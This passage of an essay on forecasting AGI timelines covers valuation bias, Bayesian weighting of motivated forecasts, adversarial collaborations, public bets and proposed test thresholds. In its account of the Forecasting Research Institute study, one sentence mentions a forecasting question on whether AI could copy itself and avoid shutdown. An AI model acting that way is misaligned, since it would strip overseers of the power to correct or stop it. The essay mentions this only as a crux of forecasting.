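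Now suppose that every investor can also sell one block short. At a valuation of $190 billion, the five most optimistic investors want to buy, the three most pessimistic sell short, and the two in the middle are indifferent. The five buyers get the three blocks sold short and the company's two. The price has fallen by more than half, and the implied chance of AGI has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

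This could make investors and researchers appear to disagree when they don't. If ten researchers held the same range of beliefs as the investors, their median in a survey would be 12.5 per cent, while the company's price would suggest that investors believed 40 per cent.

The effect should shrink as companies raise more money. If the company in the example had to sell five blocks and nobody could sell short, it would have to sell one to the investor who gives AGI a 15 per cent chance, and the valuation would fall to $235 billion. Frontier laboratories now raise more than a handful of enthusiasts can supply. Sensible optimists may also bid less when they notice that everyone else values the company lower.

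Evidence from listed shares is mixed. Miller's argument predicts that shares investors disagree about will be overpriced and so earn lower returns later. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, found instead that shares analysts disagreed about more had higher returns. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006), in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, point out that the argument applies only when investors disagree and short selling is constrained, and that earlier tests had looked at only one of these conditions. Private AI companies meet both conditions, but they have no daily share prices with which to test the argument.

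Companies that have just gone public are easier to study. CAIA's *New Support for a 40-Year-Old Theory about IPOs* (2016), from an association of investment professionals, explains that Miller expected optimists to dominate early trading because doubters would find new shares hard to short. Anthropic's shares opened about a third above their offer price, which fits his theory, but a company may also set its offer price low on purpose. If Miller is right about Anthropic, the shares should lose some of that gain once early investors can sell and short sellers can borrow shares cheaply.

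### What a motive proves

A founder's financial interest makes his statement less informative, because he might have said the same thing even if it were false. But that interest isn't evidence that he is wrong. A drug company also profits when its drug works, and some drugs do work.

Bayes' rule shows by how much. It starts from the odds that a listener gives to a claim before hearing the statement:

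new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true / chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. A founder who is raising money would predict that it will arrive by then 95 per cent of the time if it were going to, and 90 per cent if it were not. His prediction should raise the listener's estimate to only 21 per cent. A researcher with nothing to gain might make the same prediction 60 per cent of the time if AGI were going to arrive by then, and 10 per cent if it were not. Her prediction should raise the estimate to 60 per cent. The founder's motive makes his prediction very weak evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 20 per cent.

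Statements against a speaker's interest are more informative. If the same founder said that AGI would not arrive by 2030, the listener's probability would fall to 11 per cent. Warnings from laboratory heads about the dangers of AI are harder to classify, because they may invite regulation and frighten customers but also suggest to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Yann LeCun wants the field to work on a different kind of system, and would gain influence if the field lost faith in language models. Hanna and Bender's essay recommends their own book, *The AI Con*. A professor who would call language models a dead end whatever they achieved gives us no more information than the founder, and is just as likely to be right by accident. Track records would make both kinds of bias easier to correct, but Sarma and colleagues observe that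 no expert can have one for predicting AGI.

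## What evidence would narrow the disagreement

New evidence can push two people's forecasts further apart, even when they agree about what it means. Suppose Maya gives AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and Tom gives it 10 per cent. A test then produces a result that both consider four times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Using Bayes' rule, they each multiply their odds by four. Maya's odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 86 per cent, and Tom's rise from 0.11 to 0.44, or 31 per cent. The gap grows from 50 to 55 percentage points. A second such result moves them to 96 and 64 per cent, and the gap falls to 32 points.

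Maya's odds are 13.5 times Tom's at every stage, because evidence that they interpret in the same way can't change that ratio. The gap in percentage points eventually closes because probabilities bunch together near 0 and 100 per cent. The second result also has to provide new information. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so another high score might add little.

A disappointing result would bring them together faster. If the test has an 80 per cent chance of success when AGI is near and a 20 per cent chance when it isn't, a failure lowers Maya's estimate to 27 per cent and Tom's to 3 per cent, which halves the gap between them.

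Maya and Tom may also disagree about what a result means. Tom might decide that a success was equally likely whether or not general intelligence is close, because laboratories train their models on that kind of test. He would then stay at 10 per cent while Maya moved to 86. Evidence narrows a dispute fastest when both sides have agreed beforehand how much each outcome should count, because neither can then reinterpret a result they dislike.

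The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice, and it clearly doesn't hold for Maya and Tom.

### Structured attempts to find common ground

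In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could settle a dispute about AI. It brought together 11 people who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported that neither group had moved far. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the other group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

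Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But on average, the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Maya and Tom's test would close much more of their gap. Maya would expect it to close 17 per cent and Tom 35 per cent, because he thinks a failure is more likely.

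The 5 per cent figure may not apply to the dispute about when AGI will arrive. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and they disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak tests of that question, but they bear more directly on when AGI will arrive.

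The reasons for the stalemate probably do carry over. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave such arguments more weight. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

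Adversarial collaborations, in which scholars work with their opponents, rarely change anyone's mind completely. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers, such as that they now knew when each side's theory held.

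A later attempt brought together two groups with very different expectations of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written the scenario *AI 2027*. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups spent two days at a July 2025 workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out what they agreed on instead:

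- AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- "Strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not independently discover new science.

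GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count against either group, because both had allowed for the first of these. The last prediction is already in some doubt. Both groups will have been too cautious if mathematicians confirm the best of the 722 AI-produced manuscripts that Karpathy mentioned, and if mathematics counts as science.

One disagreement is about what will happen once AI can do AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI will need feedback from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it develops. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal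 technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, and people could argue about whether today's agents qualify.

Kapoor and Narayanan also help to lead CRUX, the Princeton project behind the test in which AI agents tried to answer the questions of two unpublished research papers. Before the agents started, 12 of the study's co-authors recorded their predictions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Neither paper did. One study can't show whether 30 per cent was the right estimate, but nine of 11 respondents were clearly wrong to expect that the agents would get stuck on programming errors they couldn't fix, which never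 happened.

Advance predictions can also show how people might later excuse a failure. Two thirds of the respondents said beforehand that limitations of the software harness might explain one, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with different software. They acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they want people who disagree with the team to help run future studies. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists complex software engineering, AI governance and physical tasks among the subjects the team plans to cover.

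### The questions that remain open

In a July episode, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reviewed the evidence from early 2026 and concluded that AGI was about a year closer than he had thought in January. He also described four unanswered questions that separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who expect it to take another 15 to 25 years.

One open question is how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might need the insight of the best human researchers, or many fast copies with mediocre judgement might be enough. Kirgis and colleagues say the route to automated research may not require the open-ended skills they tested in their own study.

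Current models may also lack an essential ability that today's training methods can't easily produce, such as learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples or having original ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Wiblin was unsure what to make of this, because the model had worked methodically through the possible approaches, using a technique from another branch of mathematics. He says he would change his mind if models began to have sudden insights that transformed a problem, since nobody trains them directly to do that.

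Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much practice on tasks with checkable answers improves a model's work on messier ones. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of a model, giving one much more practice at coding, and comparing how well they manage a long project with unclear goals. Wiblin suspects laboratories already have some of this evidence, but they haven't published it.

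Finally, automating AI research might not speed it up much. Wiblin recalls a researcher saying that some work that took a year of his doctorate would now take an afternoon. That is roughly a 365-fold gain in productivity on those tasks, yet over the same decade better tools did little more than keep the field's pace steady. If the supply of chips limits experiments, a laboratory that replaced its whole staff with AI might only double its speed. Wiblin thinks a tenfold or twentyfold increase is also possible.

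In July, Wiblin found some reassurance in Anthropic's index of model capabilities, which jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and then seemed to return to its old rate of growth. He added that it would be "a big deal" if the company's next release showed progress speeding up again. METR's November assessment found such an acceleration, based partly on newer internal models. By Wiblin's standard, this should shorten his timeline.

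Wiblin most wants to see AI run a business profitably. He describes two AI-run businesses that Andon Labs has opened. The Stockholm café had spent $16,000 of its initial $18,000 after two months, and the San Francisco shop had spent $30,000 of its $94,000 after three. If AI-run shops started to compete successfully with those run by people, Wiblin would take it as a strong sign that AI could soon do whole jobs.

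### The record of past forecasts

If one forecaster gives a result a 10 per cent chance, another gives it 50 per cent, and the result occurs, the odds that the second has the better understanding rise fivefold by Bayes' rule. Benchmark results have usually favoured people who expect fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts badly underestimated how soon AI would solve the FrontierMath problems. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That web page is unsigned and is a weak source for the exact figure.

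Correctly predicting benchmark results is limited evidence of skill at predicting AGI. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will master benchmarks quickly but that people will still outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years. Some confident forecasts of AGI have also failed. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual person by around the end of 2025. No system met any of the stricter definitions of AGI by then.

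*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it is a story as well as a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of its authors, Lifland explains that the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began to write, but a scenario with that much detail was almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The authors' median dates are easier to follow:

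| Author | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | About 2032 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | Not available | 2033 |

The summer figures come from FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), which warns that they may not all refer to the same event. FutureSearch had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-forecasters expected. In October 2025 it looked for signs that laboratories were using AI for their own research, as the scenario required, and found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on this. It took this as weak evidence for its own slower forecast. A year later, OpenAI had announced its automated research intern and METR had measured the acceleration at Anthropic, so the same check would have matched the scenario more closely. By November 2026 Kokotajlo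 was expecting superintelligence in 2027.

Opinion in the wider field changed direction just as quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how expected dates moved earlier after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then moved later in the second half of 2025. He recorded the episode in January 2026 to explain the new pessimism, but by the time he published it, programmers' enthusiasm for Claude Opus 4.5 had changed the mood again. He now calls the episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever released.

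Measured progress was much steadier than these moods. GPT-5 disappointed the public in August 2025, although it was on the existing trend. Within months, coding agents became useful without any visible progress on continual learning. Several prominent people who expected a longer wait had treated continual learning as a precondition for AI doing significant jobs, and their failed prediction is stronger evidence than a shift in sentiment. But the prediction was about useful agents, so continual learning may still be necessary for AGI.

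### Public bets

A bet makes two people write down what would prove one of them wrong. The best-known current example is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks taken from Marcus's essays about AGI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

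Brundage needs at least a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on these terms (20,000/22,000), so accepting them showed strong confidence. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance. A reader pointed out in a comment that the tasks include writing at the level of a Pulitzer or an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI can do most office jobs by 2027.

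An older bet had the opposite problem. Matthew Barnett and a partner named Tamay meant to bet on a long wait for AGI, but their terms also required benchmark scores and spending to rise slowly. They offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen before 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives some of the events, including a model scoring above 80 per cent on every task in MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and a training run that used $1 billion of hardware. By February 2025, traders gave the pair only an 8 per cent chance of winning.

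Some challenges are mainly publicity. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AI predictions. When Musk made his forecast about the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him again, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. An offer like this is evidence of how confident Marcus and Hankejh were, but not of how confident Musk was unless he accepted it.

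Someone who expects AGI to make money useless, or to kill everyone, has little reason to accept a bet that pays out afterwards. The doubter can solve this by paying first. Suppose Tom, the doubter, gives Maya $1,000 now, and she agrees to repay him a larger sum at the end of 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. Tom thinks there is a 90 per cent chance she will have to repay him, so he gains on average if the repayment is more than $1,111 ($1,000 / 0.9). Maya puts the chance at 40 per cent, so she gains on average if it is less than $2,500 ($1,000 / 0.4). Ignoring interest, any repayment between those amounts should suit them both. Tom also has to trust Maya to keep enough money to repay him, even though she thinks she probably won't have to.

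### Observations that could decide it

Both sides should agree on precise thresholds before the results come in. Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. People could easily disagree about whether the second has happened, as Anthropic's automation figures show. The company has passed the threshold if AI only has to do large chunks of the work under close direction, but not if AI has to lead the work.

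Neither side has accepted the thresholds proposed below. The near-term view is that AGI will probably arrive by about 2030, and the long-road view is that it will probably take until 2040 or later. The predictions are inferred from each side's arguments.

| Observation | Near-term view predicts | Long-road view predicts | Threshold | Date | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole freelance projects finished unaided | Agents complete most of them | Agents still fail when many parts have to fit together | Clients accept half of a set of new projects | End of 2027 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
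| Learning over months in one job | Agents improve steadily with experience | An experienced agent is little better than a new copy | Half as much improvement in six months as a human recruit | End of 2028 | An employer working with outside economists |
| Reliability at 99% | Agents achieve it on day-long tasks | Agents achieve it only on short or very tidy tasks | 99% success on tasks that take a person a day | End of 2028 | METR, with many more tasks |
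| Research speed-up caused by AI | It keeps rising with each generation of models | It levels off as computing and human judgement become bottlenecks | Three times the pace without AI, for six months | End of 2027 | METR or other reviewers with access to private data |
| Revenue from replacing labour | Customers buy finished work and employ fewer people to do it | Customers buy tools for staff they keep | A quarter of a laboratory's revenue comes from work that customers' staff don't check | End of 2028 | Auditors, using customers' payroll records |
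| Profitable AI-run shops | AI managers do as well as people | AI managers lose money or need rescuing | Typical profits match those of similar shops with human managers over a year | End of 2028 | Andon Labs with an independent auditor |

The freelance test needs projects that no laboratory has seen, because training on similar ones would make the result less informative. AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark that Wiblin describes, gives models a month's worth of office work with thousands of disorganised files. Even Claude Fable 5 fully completed a task only about 3 per cent of the time. The benchmark could serve as a second test if the freelance projects depend too much on skill with video or graphics.

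To measure learning on the job, an employer would have to use the same version of a model for the full six months, because gains from an upgrade could be mistaken for learning. The employer could then give the same work to the experienced agent and to a new copy that had the company's ordinary documents but none of the experienced agent's notes. If the experienced agent did much better, it would have learned something useful, whether it stored that knowledge in its notes or its weights.

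Confirming 99 per cent reliability would be expensive. An agent would have to complete about 300 tasks without failing before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below 1 per cent, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. If it failed once, the tester would need about 470 tasks. If testers pay people to try each task once, 300 day-long tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a working year. Most of METR's current tasks are much shorter. Ord's half-life model would predict 99 per cent reliability on day-long tasks before the end of 2028 if the doubling time is four months, and after it if the doubling time is seven months.

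To measure how much AI speeds up research, reviewers would have to separate its contribution from that of better chips, larger budgets and more staff. The most convincing method would be to randomly assign some projects to teams with restricted access to AI, but a laboratory racing its competitors is unlikely to agree. Without such a trial, reviewers will have to estimate the speed-up from incomplete data, as METR did.

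Revenue could understate automation if competition made AI labour very cheap, which is also the weak point in Patel's argument about spending. Payroll records would show the change more clearly. National unemployment figures are public and hard to manipulate, and commenters on Remmelt and Abramovitch's bet proposed wagers on whether the American rate would exceed 8 per cent in 2027. But a recession could push the rate that high even without AI.

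The results will quite likely be mixed. Models might triple the pace of AI research by the end of 2027 and still learn almost nothing from six months in a job. That would favour the near-term view, because a laboratory working three times as fast would have a much better chance of solving continual learning. If models passed the freelance test but less than doubled the pace of research, useful automation could spread for many years without AGI suddenly getting close.

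If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, that would also be evidence. Wiblin expects that by then the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chip and memory output that it can no longer expand its training as quickly. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 because of rapid growth in computing should therefore not simply postpone the date by a year each time it fails to arrive.

### What a fall in share prices would show

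A crash in AI shares would probably make many people less confident that AGI is near, but how much less confident they should be depends on what caused the crash. Suppose Maya thinks AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and Tom thinks it has a 10 per cent chance. They agree that the chance of a crash next year is 20 per cent if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 35 per cent if it won't. A crash should then lower Maya's estimate to 46 per cent and Tom's to 6 per cent.

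If the crash followed a rise in interest rates or a war that cut off the supply of chips, it would be almost no evidence of what models can do. It would be much more informative if it happened because customers had tried to replace staff with AI, found that it didn't work and cancelled their contracts. If Maya and Tom thought that sort of crash five times as likely in a world where AGI was not coming by 2030, their probabilities of AGI by then would fall to 23 and 2 per cent respectively. They would learn most of this from the cancellations and little more from share prices.

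A crash could also delay AGI. AI labs rely on investors and cloud companies to pay for training, so a shortage of money would slow them down even if their methods were working. Maya could lower her estimate for 2030 without changing her opinion of the technology. Share prices can also fall while a technology keeps improving, as those of internet companies did after 2000.

Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, tried to define a crash in advance. If one occurs by the end of 2026, Marcus Abramovitch pays Remmelt $25,000, and otherwise Remmelt pays him $5,000. Remmelt therefore breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. At least two of these things have to happen:

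- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt has almost certainly lost, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $17 billion. The bet would not have detected an ordinary crash in share prices, because AI shares could lose half their value in a month without bringing any of these revenues near the threshold. Investors would have lost a great deal of money, but the business itself would not have crashed, so the bet's result would still be correct.

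If a crash would be evidence against early AGI, a year without one is evidence for it. If Maya and Tom's figures are right, such a year should raise her estimate from 60 to about 65 per cent and his from 10 to 12. A crash would change their estimates more, because both already thought one unlikely.
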